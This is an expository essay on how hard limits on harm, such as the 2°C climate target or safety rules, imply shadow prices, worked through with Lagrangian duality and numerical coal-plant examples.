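# Shadow prices implied by hard limits: when a cap on harm amounts to a valuation of it

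## The claim that every binding limit contains a price

A hard limit, or guardrail, is a maximum permitted level of a harm or risk, which people must respect whatever it costs. The best-known is in the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 treaty on global warming, in which governments undertake to hold the rise in average temperature to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The clause contains no sum of money, but staying below 1.9°C would cost more than staying below 2°C. Economists often read that extra cost as the price that governments who stop at 2°C must put on avoiding a further tenth of a degree. On this reading, anyone who sets a limit also prices the harm, even without working out the figure.

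Whether a limit implies a price depends a good deal on how people chose it, and the history of the two-degree limit gives the claim little support. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the number to the economist William Nordhaus, who remarked in the mid-1970s that two or three degrees of warming would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Nordhaus offered no data, called his own procedure "deeply unsatisfactory", and by 2010 had forgotten the remark. In 1995 the German Advisory Council on Global Change reached the same number through a calculation that did not include the cost of cutting emissions. It took the warmest global average of roughly the last 800,000 years (16.1°C), added half a degree of tolerance, and subtracted the current average of 15.3°C. That left 1.3°C of further warming, which brought the total to 2°C when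 added to the 0.7°C that had already occurred. The Council of the European Union adopted the figure in 1996.

### Limits and cost-benefit analysis

Nordhaus later turned to cost-benefit analysis, which chooses the level of harm at which avoiding a little more would cost as much as the damage it would prevent. His 2008 model put the best long-run warming at about 3.5°C, reached around 2200. Later models with higher damage estimates have put it near 2°C or below, so cost-benefit analysis and a hard limit can lead to the same number for different reasons.

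The alternative is cost-effectiveness analysis, in which economists take the limit as given and look for the cheapest way to meet it, without valuing the harm. *Climate targets and cost-effective climate stabilization pathways* (Held, 2015) explains that many climate economists fell back on this method because the list of warming's impacts is far from complete, many of the known impacts have no market price, and economists disagree on how to weigh costs in the next few decades against damages over the next thousand years.

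Hardly anyone believes that warming does no damage up to 2°C and unlimited damage beyond it, as a literal reading of the limit would imply. Experts convened by the UN climate convention to review the limit rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C is safe, as Climate Home News reported in *2C warming goal is a 'defence line', governments told*. They preferred to call it a line to defend, and said that less warming would be better still. So even people who defend the limit care about harm below it, and the limit cannot be a full statement of their values. It does still involve values. The experts also concluded, according to the IPCC's summary (2016) of the review's ten messages, that judging whether the limit is adequate takes value judgments as well as risk assessments.

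### What a shadow price is

A limit *binds* if people would cause more harm without it, and is *slack* otherwise. A speed limit of 50 km/h binds on an empty avenue but is slack in a traffic jam. The same 2°C temperature limit binds for a planner who would otherwise have chosen 3.5°C and is slack for one whose damage estimates already favour stopping at 1.8°C.

The *marginal cost* of avoiding harm is the cost of avoiding one more unit. It usually differs a great deal from the average cost, because people use up the cheap measures first. *Bringing the economics of biodiversity into policy and decision-making* (Groom, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction for carbon. Analysts list every way of cutting emissions in order of cost per tonne, starting with measures such as insulation that can save money outright, and go down the list until the cuts add up to the target.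 The cost per tonne of the last measure needed is the *shadow price* of the limit, which is what society gives up by tightening it by one unit. A stricter target requires measures further down the list and so has a higher shadow price, while a slack limit, one that would be met anyway, has a shadow price of zero.

The shadow price of a carbon limit is useful even to people who have no view about the value of the climate. If a new airport emits an extra tonne and the limit stays the same, someone else has to cut a tonne, at roughly the shadow price. Legal Planet's *The Shadow Price of Carbon*, a 2015 post on an American environmental law blog, makes this point and notes that the procedure reverses the usual one. Analysts usually estimate the harm a tonne does in money, then use the result to decide how far to cut. Here the first step is to decide how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate, which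 determines the necessary cuts and then the price. The term is not used consistently. The British government briefly used the name "Shadow Price of Carbon" for an estimate of damage, until its *Carbon valuation in UK policy appraisal* (2009) proposed replacing that estimate with the cost of meeting emissions targets.

Where the harm is death, the corresponding valuation is the *value of a statistical life*, which is the sum people pay for small reductions in the risk of death divided by the number of deaths they can expect to avoid. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, gives the example of a city of a million people, each willing to pay $20 for a rule that should cut deaths from air pollution from four to two. Together they would pay $20 million to prevent two deaths, or $10 million each, without knowing whose deaths they would prevent. The Center for Growth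 and Opportunity (2020) reaches the same figure from wages, using a worker who wants at least $100 to accept an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. People in both examples choose risks for themselves, whereas a regulator chooses for others, but an analyst can still divide the cost of a rule by the deaths it prevents and compare the result with the value of a statistical life.

### The argument in four steps

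An *implied valuation* is a further claim, that whoever set the limit values avoiding one more unit of harm at the shadow price. The argument for it runs like this:

1. The limit binds.
2. Tightening it by one unit has a marginal cost.
3. Its authors could have tightened or loosened it, and did not.
4. So they value avoiding the last unit of harm at about that cost.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only a cost, which depends on technology and on the alternatives people have to give up. Even if the delegates in Paris had chosen the limit at random, modellers would compute the same shadow price for it. Steps 3 and 4 are claims about how the delegates chose the limit, and no model of the energy system can establish them.

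Still, the move from step 3 to step 4 has real force. Suppose avoiding another unit of harm costs $100. If the people who set the limit had thought avoiding it was worth $150, they would have tightened the limit, and if they had thought it was worth $50, they would have loosened it, since the last unit they did avoid also cost close to $100. They did neither, so their valuation must lie near $100. This argument works if they knew roughly what avoiding harm cost, were free to move the limit in either direction, and compared that cost with the value they placed on avoiding the harm. It is not obvious that the German council of 1995 made any such comparison.

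Gillette and Hopkins (1988) give the classic version of this argument in *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life*, a study for a US government body on administrative procedure. They write that agencies that refuse to put a figure on life still "reveal an implicit value", which anyone can infer from the cost of a rule and the lives it saves, provided the agency decides by strictly comparing costs and benefits. Even then, a yes-or-no decision gives only a bound. An agency that adopts a rule costing $70,000 per life saved shows only that it values a life at $70,000 or more, and it might have accepted a cost a hundred times as high. An analyst can narrow the estimate to a single figure only if the agency could have set the limit slightly higher or lower.

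Bickel and Friedrich (2005), in *ExternE*, the methodology of a European Commission project on the hidden costs of energy, point out that the marginal cost of meeting a pollution limit equals the marginal damage only if the limit was set at the optimum. Policy makers need estimates of damage to find that optimum, so using the cost of meeting their limit as a proxy for the damage "begs the question". The project still used this proxy as a second-best method where data on damage were missing. It treated the cost of meeting the EU's target under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, as Europeans' collective willingness to pay for early action on warming.

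Its treatment of acid rain and nutrient pollution shows where the assumption enters. The researchers took the cost of three packages of emission cuts that European governments had proposed or agreed. They estimated the benefits to health, crops and buildings in money, and the benefits to ecosystems in hectares. They derived the weight of each kind of benefit from the wording of the directives and a questionnaire to policy makers. Then they set the sum of all benefits equal to the cost and solved for the value of the ecosystem benefits, which was about €100 per hectare per year, with a range from €60 to €350. The calculation cannot be evidence for step 4 of the argument, that benefits equal costs, because it assumes that step.

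Policymakers sometimes consider costs when they set a limit, though not at the margin. In 2005 the Council of the European Union stated that the benefits of keeping to 2°C outweigh the costs. If so, 2°C is better than doing nothing, which is a much weaker claim than that the last tenth of a degree was just worth its cost. From the figures the Council quoted, Jaeger and Jaeger calculated that going from 2.5°C to 2°C would avoid damage of about 0.5% of world output in 2100 at a cost of about 0.07%. Taken at face value and without discounting, these numbers favour a limit of 1°C or even lower. Either the Council did not believe its figures or, as seems far more likely, it did not use them to choose the limit.

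Costs also change after a limit is set. Held notes that the cost of electricity from sun and wind has fallen by orders of magnitude. Cheaper alternatives tend to lower the shadow price of an unchanged temperature limit, but it would be odd to conclude that governments have come to care less about warming. At best, the argument shows what the people who set the limit would have paid given the costs they expected at the time.

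A price of this kind is also ambiguous when the harm is only possible. In a talk that Reason magazine reported, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner considered a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans and put the loss at $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Posner took the value of the loss as known and inferred a probability of 1 in 500,000 a year, which he thought much too low. Someone who took the probability as known could use the same spending to infer the value of the loss. The budget alone does not show whether officials thought the attack unlikely or gave too little weight to the deaths.

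### Three uses of the argument

People make the argument for at least three purposes, and they do not all need step 4.

A shadow price can be used to describe what the people who set a limit value. This use needs the whole argument that a limit implies a valuation, and it is easy to slip into by accident. *Carbon valuation* (2025), by the Regulatory Policy Committee, the British body that scrutinises the evidence for new regulations, defines carbon values as the monetary value "society places" on a tonne of emissions. But it then explains that the government computes them from the cost of meeting its legal targets, partly because estimates of damage are uncertain. Groom and colleagues propose the same computation for biodiversity, which the UK Treasury is considering, but they describe the result more carefully, as a price that reflects the marginal cost of an agreed target. They recommend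 it because it avoids disputes over what people would be willing to pay for wild species.

Another purpose is to check whether limits are consistent with one another. Gillette and Hopkins cite official figures for American safety rules that ran from $70,000 per life saved, for a 1980 rule on space heaters, to $132 million, for a 1979 ban on a hormone in cattle feed. Someone who wants to save lives can object to that spread without believing that any official held either valuation, since moving money from the most expensive rules to the cheapest would save more people for the same sum. The objection depends only on the costs, but it does require the harms to be of the same kind. Gillette and Hopkins did not think the variation was necessarily a problem, because circumstances may justify different valuations, for instance when some people choose a risk and others have it forced on them. Biodiversity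 raises the same difficulty because a new wood in one county does not replace a rare orchid in another, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from.

The most ambitious use of the claim is to argue that, if every limit contains a price, policymakers should choose the price openly and derive the limit from it. This is cost-benefit analysis, and it needs a valuation from somewhere other than the limit. Bickel and Friedrich accordingly forbid using their limit-based figures to set environmental regulations, but allow using them to compare one fuel with another. An outside reviewer made a similar point in the UK government's *Response of government economists to peer review comments* (2009), saying that whether a price derived from a target is appropriate depends on the policy question. *Environmental prices, uncertainty and learning* (2015) gives milder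 advice that seems harder to fault. It recommends setting a target, then prices that will deliver it, and revising both as the results come in. The shadow price can then warn that a limit may be more expensive than people will accept. Bickel and Friedrich thought that a 2°C limit might cost about €95 a tonne at the margin, five times their central value, and left open whether the public would accept it. Held compares the cost of the limit to an insurance premium, which people can agree to pay if it is small enough, without agreeing on what the climate is worth.

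### Where the inference may fail

The step from cost to valuation looks weakest in four situations. First, the people who set a limit may give the harm lexicographic priority, ranking any reduction in it above every gain in other goods, so no finite price expresses what they value. Second, the problem may be nonconvex, which means roughly that costs or harms jump, or that each additional unit adds less than the last, and there may be no price that would lead people to the outcome the limit produces. Third, under deep uncertainty, without reliable probabilities or a full list of what could happen, those setting the limit may have had nothing to compare the cost with. Fourth, the limit may be a commitment or a bargain, chosen because it is a round number that many parties can agree on, much as towns set speed limits of 50 km/h and not 47.

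How often this happens is partly an empirical question. Climate models produce shadow prices for temperature limits, and governments have officially used such prices. Records of existing safety rules show what regulators spent per death avoided, and sometimes the reasons they gave. Surveys and experiments can test whether people who say a harm is beyond price still refuse when the offer changes. Proposals to cap the chance that AI development ends in catastrophe are a harder case, because both the cost of the cap and the risk it limits are still estimates.

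## Theory: how a binding limit yields a marginal price

Economists get the shadow price of a limit from a standard problem in optimization. Someone has to decide how much of an activity to allow. The amount is x, the activity brings benefits B(x) and causes harm h(x), and the harm must not exceed a limit L:

maximize B(x) subject to h(x) ≤ L

A hypothetical country burns x units of coal a year. The coal brings benefits of B = 40x − 2x² billion dollars, and the smoke kills h = 1,000x people. People put the first units to the most valuable uses, so the marginal value of coal, 40 − 4x billion dollars a unit, falls as they burn more. With no limit on deaths, the country burns 10 units, because more coal would add no benefit. The coal then brings $200 billion in benefits and causes 10,000 deaths a year.

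Now parliament limits the deaths to 5,000. The country can burn only 5 units, and its benefits fall to $150 billion. Coal is worth $20 billion a unit at the margin and kills 1,000 people a unit, so tightening the limit by one death would cost about $20 million, which is the shadow price. By the same calculation, a looser limit of 7,000 deaths has a shadow price of $12 million. Someone who valued each death avoided at $10 million would want the country to burn coal until its marginal value fell to $10 billion a unit. That happens at 7.5 units, so they would choose a limit of 7,500 deaths.

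### The Lagrangian and its conditions

The general method goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It replaces the limit with a charge, λ, on each unit of harm. The decision-maker then maximizes an expression called the Lagrangian:

B(x) − λ(h(x) − L)

The country pays a charge of λ for every death above the limit and collects λ for every death below it. This λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the task is to find a value of it at which the country chooses to keep to the limit even though nothing forces it to.

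Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a standard course on the subject, give the conditions that the solution and its multiplier have to meet, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions after three mathematicians. They write them for minimizing a cost. For maximizing a benefit under one limit, they become:

1. h(x) ≤ L. The harm stays within the limit.
2. λ ≥ 0. The charge is never negative.
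3. λ(h(x) − L) = 0. Either the harm equals the limit or the charge is zero.
4. B′(x) = λh′(x). At the margin, the activity brings in exactly as much as the charge on its harm takes away.

Condition 3, called *complementary slackness*, is the formal version of the rule that a slack limit has a shadow price of zero. If parliament had allowed 12,000 deaths, the country would still have burned 10 units and killed 10,000 people, so λ would be zero. With a limit of 5,000, condition 4 becomes $20 billion = λ × 1,000, which again gives $20 million a death.

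So far λ is only a charge that happens to produce the right behaviour. It is also the shadow price, by what economists call the *envelope result*. Write B* for the largest benefit the country can get under the limit L. If parliament raises L by a small amount dL, the country increases its activity by dx, just enough to use up the extra room, so h′(x)dx = dL. The benefit rises by B′(x)dx. By condition 4 this equals λh′(x)dx, which is λdL. Hence

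λ = dB*/dL

In the example, B* = 40L − 2L², with L in thousands of deaths, so the slope is 40 − 4L. The slope closely approximates the effect of small changes in L. At 5,000 deaths it predicts that allowing one more death adds $20 million to B*, and the actual increase is $19.998 million.

*Convex and Linear Optimization*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, proves the result for any number of limits, assuming that the best choice and the multipliers change smoothly as the limits move. The notes explain it with a firm that has a fixed stock of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for another unit of it, which is nothing if the material is not scarce. A limit on harm has the same mathematics, with permitted deaths in place of raw materials. Read literally, then, the shadow price is what the coal burners would pay for permission to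 cause another death. Interpreting it as what parliament would pay to prevent one requires the further argument about valuation.

### What convexity adds

The four conditions only concern small moves away from x, so they can hold at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Two further assumptions rule this out.

A problem is *convex* if any mixture of two available options is also available, marginal benefits never rise as activity grows, and marginal harm never falls. The coal example is convex. In a convex problem, any x that meets the conditions is the best choice overall, as Boyd and Vandenberghe show. The shadow price also never falls as the limit gets stricter, because a mixture of the best plan for a strict limit and the best plan for a lax one always satisfies an intermediate limit and does at least as well as the average of the two. In the coal example,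 burning 3 units brings in $102 billion and burning 7 brings in $182 billion, an average of $142 billion, while burning 5 brings in $150 billion.

The other assumption is *Slater's condition*, which requires at least one option that meets the limit with room to spare. It guarantees that a finite multiplier exists. Limits of zero can violate it. Suppose an activity brings a benefit of x and a harm of x², and the law permits no harm at all. The only lawful choice is x = 0. Under a slightly looser limit L, the best benefit would be √L. The slope of √L, which is the benefit gained per unit of extra permitted harm, is infinite at zero, so the limit has no finite shadow price even though benefit and harm are both smooth functions of x. Where harm is proportional to activity, as with the coal, a ban on all deaths does have a finite multiplier, but it is not unique, because any charge of $40 million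 or more per death would stop all burning. A ban therefore gives only a lower bound on what those who imposed it might be willing to pay to prevent a death.

When both assumptions hold, the problem with a limit and the problem with a price are two versions of the same problem. This relationship is called *duality*. Suppose the coal burners have an allowance of 5,000 deaths and can buy more, or sell what they do not use, at a fixed price. At $10 million a death, they burn 7.5 units, buy 2,500 extra deaths, and end up with $162.5 billion. At $30 million, they burn 2.5 units, sell 2,500 deaths, and end up with the same amount. At $20 million, they do not trade and have $150 billion. They can never end up with less than $150 billion, because they are always free not to trade. This is *weak duality*, and it holds for every problem, convex or not. *Strong duality* means that at some price the market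 offers no advantage over the limit alone. Under Slater's condition, every convex problem has such a price, and here it is $20 million.

Duality also bounds the effect of large changes. Boyd and Vandenberghe derive an inequality which implies that loosening a limit gains at most the shadow price times the change, and tightening it costs at least that much. In the example, at $20 million a death, permitting 2,000 more deaths gains at most $40 billion, and permitting 2,000 fewer costs at least $40 billion. The true figures are $32 billion and $48 billion. So multiplying the shadow price of a climate or safety limit by a large change will overstate what society saves by relaxing the limit and understate what it pays to tighten it.

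### Everett's theorem and its direction

Half of this correspondence doesn't require convexity. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that multipliers work for any objective over any set of options, even if the curves aren't smooth or the quantities don't vary continuously.

His main theorem is that when a decision-maker chooses freely under any non-negative charge on harm, the choice is also the best possible one under a limit set at the amount of harm that results. If the country chooses a plan with 7,500 deaths when the charge is $10 million a death, no other plan can bring larger benefits with no more deaths. Such a plan would also leave the country better off after paying the charge, so the country would have chosen it instead.

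Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true solution, though he did not promise that it would find one. To use it for a given limit, an analyst guesses a price, looks at the resulting harm, and adjusts the price. For the limit of 5,000 deaths, a guess of $10 million gives too many, $30 million gives 2,500, which is too few, and $20 million is right. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, replaced the guessing with a systematic search and relaxed the theorem slightly to cover slack limits too. They also warned that for many practical problems no price produces exactly the required amount of harm, though some price may come close enough to be useful. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, a critical letter of 1965, argued that in some simple cases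 where only the objective is nonconvex, every price immediately gives an answer, but there seems to be no way to combine these answers into even a reasonable approximation of the one the analyst wants.

By the theorem, everyone who acts on a price behaves as if they had a limit. Inferring a price from a limit requires the converse, that everyone who acts on a limit behaves as if they had a price, and this is guaranteed only for convex problems. In other problems there may be a *duality gap*, where the value calculated at even the best price is higher than anyone can achieve under the limit.

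### Doubling the benefits

Even in the well-behaved coal country, parliament's limit and a price of $20 million a death lead to the same coal use only while costs stay the same. Suppose the alternatives to coal become scarce, so every unit of coal is worth twice as much. The benefits are now 80x − 4x² billion dollars, and the marginal unit is worth 80 − 8x billion dollars.

An official who applies a price of $20 million a death lets the country burn coal until the marginal unit is worth $20 billion. That now happens at 7.5 units, so the official accepts 7,500 deaths. An official who applies the limit instead keeps deaths at 5,000. The marginal unit is then worth $40 billion, so the shadow price has risen to $40 million a death, although nobody has changed how much they value a life.

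A third official might think that each death is worse the more deaths there are, perhaps because large numbers overwhelm hospitals, and value each death at $4 million multiplied by the number of deaths in thousands. At 5,000 deaths this comes to $20 million per death, so before the change all three officials behave the same way.

| Rule | Deaths before | Deaths after benefits double | Marginal cost per death avoided, after |
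|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $20 million a death | 5,000 | 7,500 | $20 million |
| Valuation that rises with the number of deaths | 5,000 | about 6,670 | about $27 million |
| Limit of 5,000 deaths | 5,000 | 5,000 | $40 million |

A single limit and its shadow price are not enough to tell the three officials apart, but their responses to a change in cost are. If costs rise and deaths increase until the marginal cost is back where it was, the official had a fixed price in mind, and if deaths do not change, the official was keeping to a limit. A response in between suggests a valuation that rises with the harm. Martin Weitzman (1974) starts from the same difference in his comparison of prices and quantities, and adds a regulator who does not know the costs.

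The test also works when costs fall. If coal became half as valuable, the official with a fixed price of $20 million would stop burning it altogether, while the official with the limit would still allow 5,000 deaths and the shadow price would fall to $10 million. If governments had been applying a fixed price to warming, the falling cost of solar and wind power would probably have led them to a limit much stricter than 2°C.

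This test is hard to run in practice. Officials must know that costs have changed and have a real opportunity to revise the rule. A statute that nobody has reopened for thirty years looks like a firm limit whatever its authors believed. The change in cost should also not affect the valuation itself. A country that suddenly becomes much richer, for example, may well start to value safety more. The best evidence would come from a rule that officials review regularly, in a field where technology rather than income has changed the cost.

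### Infinite penalty, finite price

People sometimes describe a hard limit as an infinite penalty on harm, and economists also say it has a finite price. Both are correct because they describe different things.

One can write the limit as a penalty that is zero up to 5,000 deaths and infinite above that. Maximizing benefits minus this penalty gives 5 units of coal, the same as the limit. The penalty is infinite because the decision-maker rules out every option beyond the limit. The shadow price is instead the slope at the limit, which measures how much benefit the country would gain if parliament moved the limit a little. Moving the start of the infinite penalty from 5,000 to 5,001 deaths is worth about $20 million to the coal burners.

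A finite penalty can also hold the country to the limit. Suppose it pays a fine for each death above 5,000. If the fine is $15 million, the country burns 6.25 units and pays the fine on 1,250 deaths. If the fine is $25 million, it burns exactly 5 units, because burning enough to cause one more death would bring in only $20 million. Any fine above $20 million, including an infinite one, has the same result. The shadow price is the smallest fine that makes the country keep to the limit, which here is $20 million.

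The infinite fine and the $25 million fine again differ in their effect when costs change. When the benefits of coal double, the country pays the $25 million fine and burns almost 6.9 units. Only a penalty with no ceiling keeps the country within the limit at every possible cost, so respecting a limit whatever it costs amounts to facing such a penalty. People who set such a limit do not necessarily place an infinite value on life. Under the rule, they would not give up a single dollar to reduce deaths from 5,000 to 4,999, whereas someone who placed an infinite value on life would.

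### What one price leaves out

Cutting deaths from 10,000 to 5,000 costs $50 billion, an average of $10 million per death avoided, which is half the shadow price of $20 million. If parliament can only accept or reject the limit, a vote in favour implies that it values avoiding a death at no less than $10 million on average. An analyst who reports $20 million doubles that lower bound without evidence.

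The value placed on the total remaining harm is even harder to infer from the limit. The official with a constant valuation of $20 million per death regards 5,000 deaths as a loss of $100 billion. The one whose valuation rises with the number of deaths regards them as a loss of $50 billion, since the first few deaths count for little, yet both choose the same limit. A shadow price fixes at most one point on the curve of marginal damage. It does not determine the area under the curve, which is needed to judge whether the whole activity is worth having.

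In less tidy problems, a limit implies a range of prices. Suppose the first 5 units of coal keep hospitals running, and giving any of it up would cost at least $60 million per death avoided, while anything beyond 5 units heats swimming pools and is worth at most $5 million per extra death. The curve of benefits then has a *kink* at 5,000 deaths. Every price between $5 million and $60 million leads to the same choice, so a limit of 5,000 is compatible with any valuation in that range. Kinks also weaken the cost-change test. If all the benefits double, the range becomes $10 million to $120 million, and an official with a price of $20 million still accepts 5,000 deaths, so the test can't distinguish that official from a limit-keeper.

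Indivisible choices produce a similar range. Suppose that coal comes only in whole power stations of one unit each, and that the limit is 5,500 deaths. The country runs five stations and has 5,000 deaths. Raising the limit by one death changes nothing, so the marginal price is zero, yet the limit binds, because without it there would be ten stations. An analyst can still compute the cost of a whole step. A sixth station would bring in $18 million for each extra death, and closing the fifth would cost $22 million for each death avoided. If parliament weighed lives against benefits, its valuation lay between these two figures. The range is narrow here because the steps are small. With one large station, or one drug to approve or ban, it can be enormous. When a choice involves many yes-or-no projects, a price can lead to the best selection only if that selection is an extreme point, roughly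 a corner, of the set of possibilities. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* showed this in 1968 for a problem of allocating capital.

When several limits bind at once, it can be unclear how much of the cost belongs to each. Each limit has its own multiplier, so condition 4 becomes a sum in which the marginal benefit of coal equals the charge on its deaths plus the charges on its other limited effects. Suppose a unit of coal also emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a separate law limits emissions to 250 million tonnes. Both laws now stop the country at 5 units. The $20 billion that coal is worth at the margin could imply a price of $20 million a death and nothing for carbon, $400 a tonne and nothing for lives, or $10 million a death and $200 a tonne. All three satisfy condition 4. An analyst who studied only one of the laws would attribute the whole $20 billion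 to the harm it limits, whether deaths or carbon.

The two prices can be determined separately if one harm can be reduced without the other. If power stations can fit filters that catch soot but not carbon dioxide, the price of a death is the cost of preventing the last death that filters prevent, and the rest of the marginal value of coal is attributable to carbon. So to infer valuations from real regulations, an analyst has to find a measure that affects only the harm in question, or at least know which other rules were binding at the time.

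### Simon on goals and constraints

All of this treats benefits as the goal and deaths as the constraint. Herbert Simon argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that this distinction is largely a matter of convenience. A decision in an organization usually has to satisfy several requirements, and Simon thought it made more sense to call the whole set the goal than any one of them. People tend to call a requirement a goal if it guides their search for options, and a constraint if they use it to check the options they have found.

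Such problems are usually described as having a goal and a constraint. Simon illustrated this in a later essay on rationality with the search for the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, where cost is the goal and nutrition is the constraint. But one could just as well fix the budget and look for the most nourishing diet, and with the right budget the answer would be the same food.

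The coal example can be reversed in the same way, by minimizing deaths while keeping benefits at $150 billion or more, instead of maximizing benefits under a limit of 5,000 deaths. The answer is again 5 units. The multiplier is now a twentieth of a death per million dollars, the reciprocal of the original. If a limit on deaths implies a price for life in money, then by the same reasoning a floor under income implies a price for money in lives, at the same exchange rate. We therefore cannot tell from the multiplier which of the two the country treats as fixed.

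A change in cost can distinguish the three policies. When the benefits of coal double, a government that insists on at least $150 billion needs only about 2.1 units to get it, and deaths fall to roughly 2,100. The limit-keeper stays at 5,000 deaths, and the official with a fixed price goes up to 7,500. Simon's symmetry holds for a single solution but not when circumstances change.

Simon's work raises a more serious problem for implied valuations. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, point out that later scholars often reduce Simon's idea of *satisficing*, or settling for what is good enough, to a search along one scale until something passes a threshold. In Simon's original account, people try to satisfy several distinct constraints and cannot trade a shortfall in one against a surplus in another. A regulator who satisfices in this way has one limit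 for deaths and another for costs, with no rate of exchange between them. An analyst can still compute the slope at the point where the regulator ends up, but it doesn't describe a trade-off the regulator had in mind.

Ethiraj and Levinthal also ran computer simulations of organizations with many weakly related goals. The organizations tended to stop changing, because hardly any change improved every goal at once. This is another reason to be cautious about the cost-change test, since an organization that keeps a limit fixed while costs double may be unable to change it rather than keeping it on principle.

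Whether a limit expresses satisficing depends on how people use it. In *Goals and Constraints in Decision-making* (1972), Eilon classed converting goals into constraints as a method of optimizing, along with explicit trade-offs, and setting norms as satisficing. The same limit of "no more than 5,000 deaths" can be a step in an analyst's calculation or a norm that nobody intends to weigh against anything.

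### Showing the prices to decision-makers

Analysts who use limits as a step in a calculation have a routine for it, the *epsilon-constraint method*, which *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces to work by Yacov Haimes and colleagues in 1971. They keep one quantity as the objective, turn all the others into limits, solve the problem, and then move the limits and solve it again. The solutions trace out the options in which no quantity can improve unless another gets worse, known as the *Pareto front*. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, notes that Lagrange multipliers can solve these problems, so a shadow price is available along with each solution. For the coal country the results look like this:

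| Limit on deaths | Benefits | Shadow price per death |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $102 billion | $28 million |
| 5,000 | $150 billion | $20 million |
| 7,000 | $182 billion | $12 million |
| 9,000 | $198 billion | $4 million |

The main alternative to setting limits is the *weighting method*, in which analysts attach a price to each harm, maximize the total, and vary the prices. Shamir (1983), in *Experiences in multiobjective planning and management of water resources systems*, calls the two methods equivalent because both produce trade-offs. The equivalence holds for convex problems, but on a nonconvex front, limits can reach points that no set of weights can, a practical instance of Everett's one-way theorem.

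Shamir describes planners using such a curve for the water supply of South Holland, a Dutch province with 3 million people. They computed 13 plans, measuring damage to nature in hectares weighted by importance. The cheapest plan cost 0.97 guilders per cubic metre and damaged 510 hectares, while the most expensive cost 1.58 guilders and reduced the damaged area by 584 hectares. The curve had a fairly sharp corner near the eleventh plan, which avoided much of the cheapest plan's damage for little extra money. Going further would have cost a lot for a small improvement. Shamir recommends the eleventh plan as a good compromise, which seems sensible. But a corner is close to a kink, so people with quite different views of what a hectare is worth could all agree to set a limit there, and we could infer little from it about how much any of them values a hectare.

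Sometimes the curve shows little trade-off. A perceived conflict between drinking water and spawning fish prompted the analysis of the Cedar River, which supplies Seattle. The model showed that one way of operating the river was nearly the best possible for both, so a limit on harm to the fish would have had a shadow price close to zero there, however much people cared about salmon.

Haimes and Warren Hall went a step further in the 1970s with the *surrogate worth trade-off method*, which Haimes and Hall (1975) applied to water quality. Analysts first compute the multipliers at several points on the front. They then ask decision-makers to rate the exchange each multiplier represents, usually on a scale from −10 to +10. In the coal country, the question would be whether, with deaths at 5,000 and benefits at $150 billion, they would accept one more death for another $20 million. A positive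 score means they would like to move in that direction, a negative score means they would like to move the other way, and the analysts look for the point where the score is zero. Decision-makers can therefore judge one small exchange at a time, with the totals in front of them, without having to put a value on life in the abstract.

When the people in charge give 5,000 deaths a score of zero, they are stating that the last death avoided was worth about what it cost, which the mathematics alone cannot show. If they then set the limit at 5,000, it is reasonable to read $20 million as their valuation at that point, because they saw the price before they chose the limit.

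## Theory: when no price can reproduce the limit

Every price on harm corresponds to some limit, by Everett's theorem, but a limit is guaranteed to correspond to some price only in convex problems. Even a problem with three options can have a limit that no price reproduces. Suppose a government must choose one of three ways to run a chemical plant and permits at most 7 units of harm. The last three columns of the table give the benefit of each option minus a charge for its harm.

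| Option | Harm | Benefit | Net at a price of 0.5 | Net at a price of 1 | Net at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

C breaks the limit and B is better than A, so the government chooses B. No price on harm would make it choose B. B beats A only if the price is below 2/3, because B adds 4 to the benefit and 6 units to the harm. B beats C only if the price is above 3/2, because C adds another 6 to the benefit and only 4 units to the harm. The government picks C at any price below 1 and A at any price above 1.

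We can find the duality gap by giving the government a tradable allowance of 7 units, like the coal burners'. At a price of λ, A is worth 7λ, B is worth 4 + λ and C is worth 10 − 3λ. The dual value is the minimum, over all prices, of the largest of these three values. At λ = 1 they are 7, 5 and 7. At a lower price C is worth more than 7, and at a higher price A is, so the dual value is 7. The government can achieve at most 4 within the limit, so the gap is 3.

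No constant price per unit of harm can explain the choice of B. For the indivisible power stations, comparing the last step taken with the next one gave a range of values. By the same comparison here, the government must value a unit of harm at 1.5 or more, since it rejected C, and at 2/3 or less, since it rejected A. Choosing B can still be rational if each unit of harm does more damage than the one before. If the damage is a tenth of the square of the harm, for example, B is worth 0.4 after damage and the other two are worth nothing.

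### Lotteries and repeated choices

The gap closes if the government may choose by lottery. A 70 percent chance of C and a 30 percent chance of A give an expected harm of 7 and an expected benefit of 7, which equals the dual value. Brooks and Geoffrion suggested this interpretation in 1966 and added that if lotteries are acceptable, the problem should have included them from the start.

They are usually acceptable when the choice is repeated, and then they need not involve chance. With 100 such plants and a joint limit of 700 units, the government can run 70 plants as C and 30 as A. Total harm is then exactly 700 units and the benefit is 700, compared with a benefit of 400 if every plant ran as B. With 101 plants and a limit of 707, the best plan is 70 plants as C, 30 as A and one as B, for a benefit of 704. The total gap is still 3, as for a single plant, but it is now only about 0.03 per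 plant.

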